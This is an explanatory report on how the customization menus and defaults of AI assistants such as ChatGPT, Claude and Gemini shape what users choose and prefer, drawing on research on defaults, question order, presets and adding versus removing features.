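# How the menu of customization options shapes what users want from AI

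## What users can adjust in an AI assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini converse in ordinary language and, on request, draft text, write code or look things up. A large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text, produces their replies. The company that makes each assistant sets its default style. Most companies also let users adjust that style, for example by choosing from a list of personalities, changing the number of emoji or writing their own instructions.

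When users customize an AI assistant, they can only choose among the options the company offers. Psychologists and economists have long found that the way a choice is presented affects what people choose. Few experiments have tested how far this holds for AI assistants, or whether the settings also affect what people want later.

The menu consists of the dimensions a company lets users adjust (such as warmth), the options on each dimension, and their order and labels. It differs a good deal between assistants.

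### ChatGPT's controls

OpenAI puts ChatGPT's main controls on a settings page called Personalization. The first, "Base style and tone", is a drop-down list of personalities. Each personality is a preset, a bundle of settings that the user chooses as a whole and can refine afterwards. OpenAI's help page on personalities lists a standard style, Default, and six alternatives.

| Preset | Manner | Uses OpenAI suggests |
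|---|---|---|
| Professional | Formal and precise, at ease with business jargon | Workplace documents |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty, reflects the user's thoughts back | Personal reflection, planning |
| Candid | Direct but encouraging, with clear next steps | Gut checks on plans and drafts |
| Quirky | Playful, with jokes and odd metaphors | Brainstorming, creative writing |
| Efficient | Short and plain | Technical tasks, checklists |
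| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry, still practical | Usable answers with some entertainment |

ChatGPT's presets change over time. Professional, Candid and Quirky arrived with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. A Nerdy preset was still available that December but has since been removed.

Below its base style presets, ChatGPT has four controls that OpenAI announced on 19 December 2025 and calls Characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* criticizes these options as uninspiring and favors sliders instead. In a looser sense the controls already are sliders, because each sets one dimension to one of several ordered levels. The seven base styles and four three-level controls allow 567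 combinations, not counting any instructions the user writes.

A default is the option that applies unless the user changes it. OpenAI also uses "Default" as the name of a personality, which it describes as clear and neutral, though its own samples are chattier than that. Asked whether ants farm fungi, Default replies that some ants are "basically tiny mushroom farmers", and it uses a rocket emoji in its reply to a request for a space-themed game. In *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, the columnist Kim Komando (2026) complains that ChatGPT on its default setting gives a compliment before answering whether a plan is any good. A user who changes nothing therefore still gets a personality chosen by OpenAI. Komando adds that almost nobody she knows has touched the controls, though this is an impression rather than a count.

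A preset does not change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules. It also does not apply to the emails, résumés or code that a user asks for, which follow the user's request instead. Saved memories and custom instructions (text the user writes about how ChatGPT should respond) can weaken or override the preset.

On the web, ChatGPT's Warmth menu offers More, Default and Less, and starts on Default. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives sample More and Less replies to a request for interview tips. The More reply begins "You've got this" and recommends having a few strong stories, practicing out loud and being genuinely curious about the team. The Less reply is a plain list that runs from company research to checking the logistics. The samples differ in advice as well as tone, since the warm one omits both company research and logistics, although OpenAI says the cooler setting changes the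 tone and keeps length and completeness the same. A user who prefers one sample may therefore be reacting to its advice rather than its warmth. OpenAI gives no sample for Default, so users can't compare either reply with one from the setting they start on.

A user may want blunt criticism of a cover letter and, a few days later, encouragement the night before the interview. The tone setting applies across chats, so the same level has to serve both occasions unless the user changes it or asks for a different tone in the conversation.

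The way options are labeled matters, as well as the levels they offer. Framing is a difference in how someone describes or arranges the same options, and OpenAI and Komando frame the Candid preset differently. OpenAI introduces it as "direct and encouraging" and promises a voice that is still rooting for the user. Komando describes it as direct, honest feedback with next steps, and recommends it to readers who are tired of a cheerleader. Someone who wants less warmth might well choose Candid after reading Komando's column but pass it over after reading OpenAI's help page.

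### Claude, Gemini and a companion app

Anthropic is removing the styles menu from its assistant Claude. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains that the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles are being dropped, and that the menu will disappear once the migration is complete. A fourth style, Learning, becomes a skill, which is a saved set of instructions that the user switches on. Styles that users wrote themselves also become skills, but they start switched off, so users must turn them on to keep using them. The remaining options are mostly free text. Users can describe the tone they want for all their conversations, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* describes separate instructions that apply only within one project.

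Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, still has presets. *Output styles* lists four besides the default: Proactive, Concise, Explanatory and Learning. A programmer can also set the style by typing its name into a file. If the name does not match exactly, including capitalization, the tool uses the default, so some people who tried to switch may still be using the default.

Google's Gemini also relies on free text. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* tells users to enter what they want Gemini to remember, with examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Gemini has separate instructions in Google's office software, and *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* suggests asking for a "professional but enthusiastic tone". Google extended those instructions to more of its office programs in September 2026 (*Custom instructions for Gemini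 in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). An empty box has no levels or list of personalities, so our interviewee would have to think of warmth unprompted and find words for it. Google's examples still act as a partial menu, because they show users some requests and leave out others.

Companion apps, which people use more for company than for tasks, offer different options. According to Replika's *How do I change my relationship status*, users can choose a friend, romantic partner, sister or brother, or mentor, and the choice sets the tone of the chats. Everything except friend requires a paid subscription. Traits such as Sassy also cost coins or gems, according to Replika's *How do Traits Interests work*. This menu ties warmth to a social role and a price, so a user who stays with "friend" may be doing so to save money.

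### How a setting reaches the model

A click on "More" has to become a difference in the text that the model produces. Developers have three ways to bring that about.

The simplest way to apply a setting is to add text to the prompt. Each time the user sends a message, the application assembles a longer document: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a sentence or two for each setting, the user's own instructions and the conversation so far. The model generates a reply that fits the whole document. The model stays the same for everyone. Claude Code works this way. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Output styles* describes its default style as the existing system prompt. ChatGPT's sliders probably work this way too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that they likely extend the custom instructions feature, and OpenAI words its descriptions of them much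 like instructions to a model ("Sound more sincere and kind"). This method would also explain why a saved memory can outweigh a preset, since both would be passages in the same document. That is not proof, because a model with a personality trained into it would also respond to instructions.

The second way is training. The developer writes a description of a personality, has the model produce many replies, and has human raters or another model score how well each reply fits the description. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually when a cue for the preset is present. This can produce a more consistent character than a few lines of prompt. It also takes work in advance for each personality, which is one reason to expect a short list of presets.

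A developer can also change the model's internal activity while it generates a reply, a technique called activation steering. At each layer of the network, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, a vector *h*. Researchers feed the model many warm replies and many cool ones, average the vectors for each group, and subtract the cool average from the warm one. The result, *v*, is a direction that roughly corresponds to warmth. During a conversation, the system replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α makes the reply warmer, a negative one makes it cooler, and zero has no effect. Because α can take any value, it works as a continuous slider, although large values tend to garble the text. OpenAI does not state in its help pages which of these methods its controls use.

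With all of these methods, the developer decides how much warmth "More" stands for. That amount can change even if nobody touches the setting, because the same added sentence or the same α may have a stronger effect on next year's model. A user's saved "More" may therefore produce different behaviour from when they chose it.

### The case for customization

In *The power of personalized AI* (2025), OpenAI argues for letting users choose how ChatGPT behaves. A scientist may want a lab assistant, while a person caring for an elderly relative may want a supportive tone, and no single personality will suit both. OpenAI has a product to sell, but its argument holds regardless, because people differ in what they find helpful and any fixed personality will irritate some of them.

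A menu with only three levels of warmth, More, Default and Less, could in principle give users most of the benefit of a much finer control. Suppose each user's ideal level lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and mismatch is measured as the square of the distance between that ideal and the assistant's actual level. If ideals are spread evenly along the scale, the best single level is 1/2, and the average mismatch is 1/12. If the assistant instead offers three levels, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and every user picks the nearest, the average mismatch falls to 1/108, a ninth of what it was.

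The calculation assumes that users open the menu and find the level nearest their ideal. It also assumes that each user has an ideal before seeing the menu and that the menu doesn't change it. If users' ideals shift towards what the company offers, a close match between ideals and options no longer shows that the menu has served people well, because the menu partly created the wants it satisfies.

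### Picking, saying and wanting

The claim that a menu shapes what users want can mean that it changes what they pick, what they say they prefer when asked, or what they still want when they no longer see the menu. What a user picks or says on a given menu is an expressed preference, while a lasting preference persists over time and across menus. It is easy to mistake evidence about one kind of preference for evidence about the other.

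A change in what users pick is the easiest to demonstrate. A company could split its new users at random and give half of them a Warmth menu that opens on Default and the other half one that opens on More, with the same three options and the same model. If more people in the second half end up on More, the arrangement of the menu caused it. Researchers call this a menu effect, meaning a change in what people choose that comes from the other options on offer or from their arrangement. Ordinary usage figures are a poor substitute for the random split. For instance, OpenAI introduced three presets along with GPT-5.1, so a comparison of users' picks before and after would involve two models as well as two menus.

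A menu can change what people pick without changing their opinions. Our interviewee might stay on More out of indifference, or without ever having opened the page. To find out whether the menu also changes what users say, a researcher has to ask both halves the same question, away from the settings page. The researcher could show pairs of replies that give identical advice in warmer and cooler words, and ask which one the person prefers. Asking for a rating from 1 to 10 of how warm an assistant should be would not settle the question, since someone who has just used a menu that stops at More may mean something different by an 8. Even with paired replies, some people will answer so as to agree with the setting they already have. Adding a group that has never seen a menu would provide a baseline and show which of the two menus had changed people's answers.

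Lasting preferences take longer to test. A user may still be on More a month later only because the application saved the setting. The researcher would have to clear everyone's settings, show them all the same new menu, with different labels and no default, and see whether those who began on More still choose the warmer replies. Even a clear difference between them and other users would have two possible explanations. Choosing More, or just accepting it, may have shaped their preference, or they may have come to like warm replies after reading them for a month. To tell these apart, the researcher would need to assign another group to a warm assistant for the month without showing them a menu.

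## How defaults steer choices

How much a default reveals about the users who keep it depends on why they keep it. A ChatGPT user who has never opened the Personalization page has warmth set to Default, and so does one who has read all three options and thinks Default suits them best. The setting is much better evidence of what the second user wants.

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep a default: it saves effort, they take it as a recommendation, and once it is their starting point, they notice what they would lose by changing it. More than one of these reasons may apply to the same choice.

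### Saving effort

To change ChatGPT's warmth, a user has to find the settings page, read the options and work out which would be better. In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues distinguish the physical effort of making a change from the mental effort of deciding what one wants. Either can keep people on a default they like less than another option.

In the earlier example, users' ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the menu offers 1/6 (Less), 1/2 (Default) and 5/6 (More). Suppose the effort of changing the setting bothers users as much as a squared mismatch of 1/9. A user whose ideal *x* is above 2/3 is closer to More than to Default, and the gain from switching, before counting that effort, is (*x* − 1/2)² − (*x* − 5/6)² = (2/3)(*x* − 2/3). This gain exceeds 1/9 only when *x* is above 5/6, so half of the users closest to More stay on Default, as do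 half of those closest to Less. Two thirds of all users end up on Default, although it is the closest level for only one third.

If the same menu defaulted to More, everyone with an ideal above 1/2 would stay there. The share of users on More would rise from one sixth to one half, even though no one's ideal had changed.

People who keep a default to save effort therefore reveal only that no other option is better by enough to justify switching. In the example, someone on Default could have an ideal anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6. A switch is more informative, since only users with ideals above 5/6 move to More. If someone doesn't know the setting exists, leaving it alone reveals nothing about how much warmth they want.

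The strength of a default also affects how far it can pull people. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) advise policymakers who want to raise an average outcome and must choose a default from a series of ordered options. They recommend placing a weak default just above the options that many people would pick anyway, but say a strong one can go well above them. A company that wanted its users on a warmer setting could follow the same advice.

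Defaults have more influence when people decide quickly. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) ran experiments in which people decided whether to donate to a charity or similar organization. In one, online workers received a ten-cent bonus. Some gave it away unless they clicked on a smiley face, while others kept it unless they clicked. Across the experiments, making donation the default raised donations among people who decided quickly, but had little or no effect among those who took longer. The pattern held when the researchers imposed a time limit, even when participants did not know there was one. Few people are likely to spend long on an emoji setting, so its default may have a strong effect.

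### Taking the default as advice

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein argued in 2006 that people treat a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. This can be a reasonable inference, because someone who favors an option is more likely to make it the default.

Suppose a new user thinks there is a 50% chance that the standard level of warmth will suit her. She thinks a company would make this level the default with probability 0.8 if it suited people like her, and with probability 0.3 if it did not. Once she sees that it is the default, she should raise her estimate to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 73%. Keeping it is then sensible even if changing it would take no effort. But if she thinks the company would have chosen whatever kept people chatting longest, whether or not it suited them, the two probabilities are equal and her estimate should stay at 50%.

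A user who follows a default for this reason shows trust in the developer more than a preference for the option, and she might change her mind if she learned how the developer picked it. Consistent with this, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, cite evidence that defaults are less effective when people don't trust the person who designed the choice. Defaults can even backfire. White and colleagues review an earlier study in which skeptical shoppers turned away from the default settings on products such as computers.

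### Starting from the default

A default can also change how people weigh the options. People tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and they may treat the default as something they already own, so that giving it up counts as a loss. Suppose a user values the extra encouragement of More at 3 points and the greater brevity of Default at 2. If she weighed gains and losses equally, she would choose More wherever she started. If losses count double, she would gain 3 points and lose 4 by moving from Default to More, so she stays on Default. If she had started on More, she would gain 2 and lose 6 by moving to Default, so she would stay on More.

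This user sincerely prefers the option she keeps, at least while she is choosing, but the default helped produce that preference. With a different default, she would have preferred another option.

Dinner and colleagues tested this explanation against the other two. They asked 190 people to imagine that a contractor had just fitted 18 light bulbs in their home. The bulbs were either incandescent ($9 for the set) or energy-saving fluorescent ($54), and the contractor offered to swap them without charging for labor. When the incandescent bulbs were already in place, 44% of people chose them, compared with only 20% when the fluorescent bulbs were in place.

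Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts. They tended to list the installed bulb's advantages earlier, and to list more of them. These differences statistically accounted for the effect of the default. Participants also rated whether they had chosen an option because it was easier or because the contractor seemed to want it, but neither rating predicted whether they kept the default.

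That experiment could not show that the thoughts caused the choice. In a later one, Dinner and colleagues told 126 people which bulb to argue for first. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people began with the installed bulb, but by only 7 points when they began with the other bulb, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So a default may work partly because people first think of reasons to keep it, and then have trouble thinking of reasons to switch.

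The light-bulb scenario is a poor guide to how much effort matters in whether people keep an AI assistant's default settings. The contractor asked everyone a question, so keeping the installed bulbs saved almost no work, but users of an assistant have to look for the settings page themselves. The ratings may also have missed people who took the default as advice without realizing it.

What a designer should do about a default depends on why people keep it. If switching takes too much effort, Dinner and colleagues recommend making it easier and setting the default to what people would choose without one. If people mistake the default for advice, the designer can say that it is not a recommendation. If the default shapes the preference itself, the designer has to predict which option people will be happier with. Users' settings can't identify the right default in that case, because they partly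 reflect the current one.

### How large the effect is

In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that enrolled new employees in a retirement savings plan unless they declined. According to White and colleagues, 86% of employees joined when enrollment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up themselves. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the default determined whether at least 36 in every 100 employees joined. Defaults can therefore affect important choices like retirement savings as well as minor ones like emoji.

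Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who got an option unless they opted out with people who got it only if they opted in. The average difference between the two groups was 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

For yes-or-no choices, the size of *d* in percentage points depends on how popular the option is to begin with. The researchers calculated *d* as 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂, where *p*₁ is the share choosing the option when it is the default and *p*₂ is the share when it is not. A *d* of 0.68 could mean a rise from 33% to 67%, or from 5% to 29%. Across the 38 yes-or-no comparisons, the average difference was 27 percentage points. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the researchers' article in Behavioral Scientist, describes this as choosing the option "27 percent more often", which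 is a different quantity. A rise from 5% to 29% is 24 percentage points, but it makes the option almost six times as popular.

The effect of defaults varies widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that people chose an option less often when it was the default. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the variation.

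Defaults had larger effects on purchases and other consumer decisions, and smaller effects on environmental ones. They also had larger effects when the design made the default look like a recommendation (adding 0.32 to *d* for each step on a scale from 0 to 2) or like the status quo (adding 0.31), though the status quo result was weaker under a stricter statistical check. Designs that made it easier to keep the default did not have larger effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about this last result, because two coders had to judge each design from its description and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out.

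Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults have more influence over choices people care less about, which might explain why they affect environmental decisions less. *The Nudging Effect of Default Options*, another meta-analysis, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), also found stronger effects on decisions about money than on those about health or the environment, and stronger effects in Western than in Eastern cultures. An assistant's tone is a consumer choice that many people probably care little about, so its default may be fairly strong. But Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2017, years before ChatGPT existed, so their average does not predict how much defaults matter on its settings page.

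### Are the published effects too large?

Journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, which can inflate the average effect across published studies. Concern about this bias became prominent in 2022 in a dispute about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Mertens and colleagues had pooled hundreds of results on many kinds of nudges, including defaults, and reported a moderate average effect. Maier and colleagues replied that no evidence for an average effect remained after they corrected for publication bias.

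Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for the same problem in 2019. If small studies with weak results go unpublished, a plot of effect sizes against precision becomes lopsided. They used a method that estimates which studies are missing and fills them in, which added eight studies and raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. If weak results had been missing, one would expect the average to fall. A separate test found no significant lopsidedness. Neither result is very reassuring, because such tests are unreliable when effects vary as widely as these do.

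The reply by Maier and colleagues averages the effects of all kinds of nudge, so it does not show that defaults have no effect. An average near zero could include some nudges that work well and many that hardly work. The reply is still a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.68, since default studies appear in the same journals. The meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues can't settle the question either if it rests on much the same published work. The retirement result does not depend on any average, although it may be famous partly because it is so large. White and colleagues point to less successful cases, including a policy study in which making organ donation the default failed to increase donation. Defaults clearly change some choices a lot, but their effect on the use of AI settings has to be measured directly.

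### Making everyone choose

The 2019 meta-analysis compared each default with its opposite, so it can't show what people would do without a default. Active choice, in which everyone must pick an option, provides that baseline. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. White and colleagues report that 82% agreed when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default. Almost all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults therefore came from the non-donor default lowering agreement.

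The 79% may not be the true level of support. Active choice removes the effort saved by doing nothing and the preselected option, but people can still guess what the designer wants. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered experiment with 602 Americans, repeated and extended the work of McKenzie and colleagues. In the extension, people still drew conclusions about the designers' attitudes when there was no default. They also saw having no default as closer to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. The organ donation experiment measured choices rather than inferences, and the choices people made without a default were much closer to those made when donation was the default.

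Active choice also takes time, and some people may not know enough to choose well. If an assistant made every new user pick a level of warmth before reading a single reply, many would have to guess from the labels. Asking after a week would give them some experience, but by then they would be used to the company's default.

### Automatic reasoning in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a rare case in which a company changed an AI default and its chief executive published figures from before and after. The change affected reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted one generally had to select it. GPT-5 introduced a router, which Fortune (2025) describes as automatically switching to deeper reasoning when needed.

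On 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan (LatestLY, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) concluded from these figures that few people had used the old model picker to upgrade from the standard model, GPT-4o.

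The figures show that many more people used reasoning, but not that more people wanted it. Someone who typed the same hard question the day before and the day after the launch could count as a non-user and then as a user without noticing any difference. The figures also don't rule out that people wanted reasoning before the launch, since some free users may have wanted better answers all along without knowing that another model could provide them.

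The comparison is rough even as a measure of the default's effect on use. GPT-5 was a new model as well as a new default, and its launch drew a lot of attention. Usage limits also changed. According to The Decoder, paying customers at first had much less access to reasoning than before, and OpenAI raised the limits after complaints. Altman announced an increase for Plus users on the same day he gave his figures.

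The old figures also give a rough idea of how many people change a setting at all, though a daily share can understate the number. If 30% of free users had each selected a reasoning model on one day a month, the average daily share would have been only 1%, so the figure of under 1% is compatible with a sizeable minority having tried one. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, which covers a later version of the controls, says that users "largely ignored the model switcher" but gives no number. Neither source counts how many people open the Personalization page, where a user might set the tone once and never return.

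Later in August 2025, OpenAI gave users back some manual control by adding a choice between automatic, fast and thinking modes. Altman predicted that most users would want the automatic one. In December, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe this as a way to "maximize choice". These users now got the fast model by default and had to select Thinking from a menu. If they had come to want reasoning during the four months when ChatGPT supplied it automatically, more of them should have selected it afterwards than before GPT-5. The announcement gives no figures for this comparison.

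Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved the option from the main list of models to a Configure menu, where it stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used it. Two people with the same needs could therefore have different settings if their last chats had differed.

The amount of reasoning behind a setting also changed. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time in January 2026, saying that users preferred faster responses, and shortened it again slightly in February. People who had left the setting alone got less reasoning than before. If OpenAI was right about its users, the new default reflected what other people liked, which is a reasonable basis for following it. Shorter thinking also generally costs a company less, and users can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

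Some users who are on a default originally chose something else. When OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, it moved everyone who had selected it to the default personality. Their current settings then looked the same as those of people who had never made a choice.

By August 2026, free users had a Think button for harder questions, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that let Plus and Pro subscribers set how much thought went into each answer. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* reported that ChatGPT could still move from the lowest level to the next by itself. By late October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told Plus and Pro users on the web to choose the level themselves, while business customers still had a setting that controlled automatic thinking.

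Free users have gone from selecting reasoning by hand to getting it automatically and back again. Before GPT-5, under 1% of them selected it. If a larger share now press Think, they may have come to want reasoning after experiencing it, but the new button may also be easier to find than the old picker. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to show the same button to new users who had never had automatic reasoning.

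## Presets, order of questions, and adding versus removing features

Setting up an assistant usually involves several choices, each with its own default. The company decides which question comes first, whether users begin with a preset, and which features start switched on. Most experiments on these decisions come from other fields, especially research on car configurators, where customers choose one attribute at a time.

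### The order of the questions

The order in which customization questions are asked can change what people choose. *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010) reports three field experiments with custom-made suits and cars. Changing the order changed the suits people designed, and both the design and the price of the cars they bought, because it changed how likely they were to accept the firm's default. In theory, a buyer who knows how much she values each color and each engine, and who can go back and change any answer, should end up with the same car whichever question comes first.

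*A Better Choosing Experience* (Iyengar and Agrawal, 2010), a later magazine article co-written by Sheena Iyengar, one of the car study's researchers, describes the study. A German manufacturer's customers made eight design choices with 144 options in all. One group began with interior color (56 options) and exterior color (26), and worked down to interior decor and the gearshift, which had four options each. The other group made the same choices in reverse order. Buyers who started with the long lists considered every option carefully at first, but soon tired and settled for the default. They also ended up less satisfied with their cars.

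An earlier conference paper with the same title, *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), attributes the effect to mental depletion. It assumes that people tend to choose an option once it seems good enough, that judging each option uses up a limited mental resource, and that people spend it as if the current question were almost the last.

Suppose a buyer has the same tastes and can weigh 100 options before she runs out of energy, whatever order the questions come in. If she starts with the long lists, she uses 82 on the two colors, finishes at most one more question, and takes the default on the other five or six. If she starts with the short lists, she finishes seven of the eight questions and runs out partway through interior color.

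The effect on price depends on which questions come last and how much their defaults cost. The conference paper points out that a firm could use this to raise its revenue. The same approach might work for settings that have no price. For example, a company that wanted to train its models on people's chats could ask for permission after a long series of questions about style, with permission switched on by default.

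*Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration* (Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer, 2021) reports the same order effect in a randomized experiment with 596 people. Participants chose more defaults when the questions with many options came first. With that order, they also found choosing easier and were more satisfied with their choices, unlike the car buyers, who were less satisfied. Figl and colleagues suggest that the easy questions at the end shaped people's impression of the whole process and made them less skeptical of defaults. If so, a company could not rely on satisfaction ratings to detect that its users had stopped paying attention.

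### Does choosing wear people out?

Order may affect how often people accept defaults even if mental depletion is the wrong explanation. *Decision Fatigue, Choosing for Others, and Self-Construal* (Polman and Vohs, 2016) tested depletion more directly, with 450 people online. Some made nine choices for themselves, some made nine for another person, and the rest only rated how hard the choices would be. Everyone then advised an organization whether to keep an investment fund expected to earn 8.15% or switch to one expected to earn 8.65%. Of those who had chosen for themselves, 52% recommended keeping the old fund, compared with 38% of those who had chosen for someone else and 35% of those who had made no choices.

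People who chose for others faced just as many decisions and took about as long, so the number of choices cannot be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, Polman and Vohs found that students who chose for a friend enjoyed choosing more than students who chose for themselves, and afterwards drank more of an unpleasant vinegar mixture, a test of self-control. The difference in enjoyment statistically accounted for the difference in drinking. People may therefore fall back on defaults partly because they dislike choosing.

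The broader theory, that self-control draws on a limited resource, has replicated poorly. In two large projects, published in 2016 and 2021, many laboratories ran depletion experiments to a common plan. Both projects, the second led by Vohs, found effects close to zero. They used laboratory self-control tasks, so people may still tire of a configurator with 144 options.

Another customization experiment is hard to reconcile with depletion. In *Discrepant Fluency in Self-customization*, Wilcox and Song (2011) had 113 students customize a laptop in two sets of seven features. In the first set, some students removed premium features and others added them, and removing took longer. In the second set, everyone started with basic versions and could add upgrades. If removing features had worn students out, they should have kept more of the basic versions. Instead they added more upgrades than the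 other students, an average of 4.11 compared with 3.24. The difference disappeared when the researchers told students beforehand that most people found the second set easier. Wilcox and Song conclude that when a decision is unexpectedly easy, people mistake the ease for liking the feature. But seven choices between two versions are much less tiring than a list of 56 colors, so depletion could still matter in longer processes.

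Earlier answers can also influence later ones because people infer their own tastes from them. In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues found that this effect was weaker when people had merely accepted a default.

Mental depletion is therefore a doubtful explanation, but the order effect doesn't depend on it. The buyer in the example would accept the same defaults if she had run out of time or patience. She might also feel, after choosing from 56 colors, that four gearshifts were not worth much thought.

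ChatGPT's settings page puts its longest list first, but its base styles and tone controls total only 19 options, so few users are likely to tire before the end. The findings of the car experiment apply better to a long setup questionnaire.

### Starting from a preset

A preset can spare users most of these questions. *Product Customization via Starting Solutions* (Hildebrand, Häubl and Herrmann, 2014) compared the standard process, in which customers choose every attribute in turn, with one in which they pick one of several ready-made products and then refine it, much as a ChatGPT user might pick Professional and then turn down the emoji.

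Hildebrand and colleagues ran nine studies, three of them in field settings, with shirts, cars, vacation packages, jewelry and financial products. People who started from a preset found choosing less complex and were more satisfied with the result. They also did more to imagine themselves using the product, and they bought versions with more features and higher prices. In an earlier paper on the same idea, *Product Customization via Starting Solutions* (2013), presets also made people less uncertain about their preferences. It included a field experiment with a car manufacturer's customers.

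Lower uncertainty could mean that the presets helped people recognize what they already wanted, or that people adopted a preset's settings as their own preferences. A study could test this by assigning the first preset at random and letting everyone change every setting. If people with similar tastes ended up with different settings depending on which preset they saw first, the preset would have influenced their choices.

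In *When the First Is Not the Worst*, Dieckmann, Wentzel and Mendl-Heinisch (2020) asked 121 people to configure an imaginary desk chair with nine attributes, each with two to seven options. Everyone started with the same preselected options, and only the description of those options varied. The researchers measured how far people moved from this starting point.

| How the researchers described the starting chair | Average number of attributes changed, out of nine |
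|---|---|
| Based on the participant's own preferences | 2.75 |
| Preselected by the manufacturer to simplify the process | 3.98 |
| Random | 4.65 |

Even people who believed that the options were random kept almost half of them. Some would have chosen the same options anyway, but there is no way to know how many because no group started from scratch. Comparing the groups that were given different descriptions is more informative. People in the first group had answered questions about comfort, appearance, affordability and their height, but their answers had no effect on the chair. They kept more of its options than the others did, even though it fitted them no better.

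Dieckmann and colleagues expected people to keep the "personalized" chair because they would see it as the manufacturer's recommendation, but ratings of how strongly the manufacturer endorsed it did not explain the result. People may just have believed the chair suited them. An assistant that asked a few questions and then presented a style as "made for you" might likewise persuade users to keep settings they would have changed under a plainer label.

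Counting how many settings people change can understate the influence of a default, because people may change a setting but stay close to where it started. In *The Effect of Default Options on Choice*, a study of a simulated racing-bike configurator, making one level of a feature the default also increased sales of nearby levels.

People who choose their own preset would probably stay closer to it than people who receive one at random, because they can pick one that already suits them. Leaving the settings alone may then mean that they chose well. A longer list of presets makes a close match more likely but is harder to choose from. According to Dieckmann and colleagues, the benefits that Hildebrand and colleagues found shrink when there are too many presets.

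### Adding features or removing them

Option framing is whether people are asked to add features to a basic product or remove them from a full one, when the same final products are available either way. Park, Jun and MacInnis, in *Choosing What I Want Versus Rejecting What I Do Not Want* (2000), gave 126 business students a list of ten optional features for a car. Some started with the base model and added the features they wanted, while others started with the fully loaded model and deleted those they didn't want. Students who added features ended up with 4.65 on average, compared with 6.91 for those who removed them. The students who removed features also took longer and found the task harder, but they enjoyed it more and thought they had got better value.

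Park and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the extra weight people give to losses. Someone who deletes a feature loses its benefits, while someone who adds it loses money, and earlier research suggests that people mind losing quality more than losing money. Wilcox and Song saw the same pattern in their laptop experiment, where students who removed features kept an average of 4.09 of the first seven, while those who added features chose 3.39.

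The starting point mattered mostly for features people cared less about. In a second study by Park and colleagues, with 302 students, those who removed features ended up with an average of 2.68 less important ones, compared with 1.76 for those who added features. The number of important features hardly differed (4.00 and 3.80). A third study found the same pattern.

Suppose an assistant comes with ten behaviours switched on, including compliments, emoji, follow-up questions and remembering past chats. A user who hates compliments will probably turn them off, and would never have added them to an assistant that started without them. But she may leave a behaviour she barely notices at its default setting, whether on or off. If most users have follow-up questions switched on, that may be more because the questions were on by default than because users like being asked.

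The effect may be smaller for an assistant than for a car, partly because users can reverse a setting whenever they like. When Park and colleagues told students that the dealer would not allow changes after purchase, those who removed features ended up with 1.24 more features on average than those who added them. Without that rule, the gap was 0.46. Adding a behaviour to an assistant is also usually free, so users who start from a bare one have less reason to hold back. And some users dislike emoji and would be glad to remove them, whereas few car buyers would object to a free sunroof.

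Other differences work in the opposite direction. The students had to go through the whole list, but many users never open the settings page and would keep all ten behaviours. The students were also making imaginary purchases, so their answers may not predict what people do with a product they use every day.

Starting with every feature included can also put people off. In the third study, Park and colleagues asked some students to imagine that they weren't planning to buy a car. On a seven-point scale, these students rated their likelihood of buying one at 2.52 if they had to remove features and 3.50 if they added them. The researchers attribute the lower rating to the loaded model seeming more expensive. That reason would not apply to a free assistant, but a first reply full of compliments and emoji could still drive new users away.

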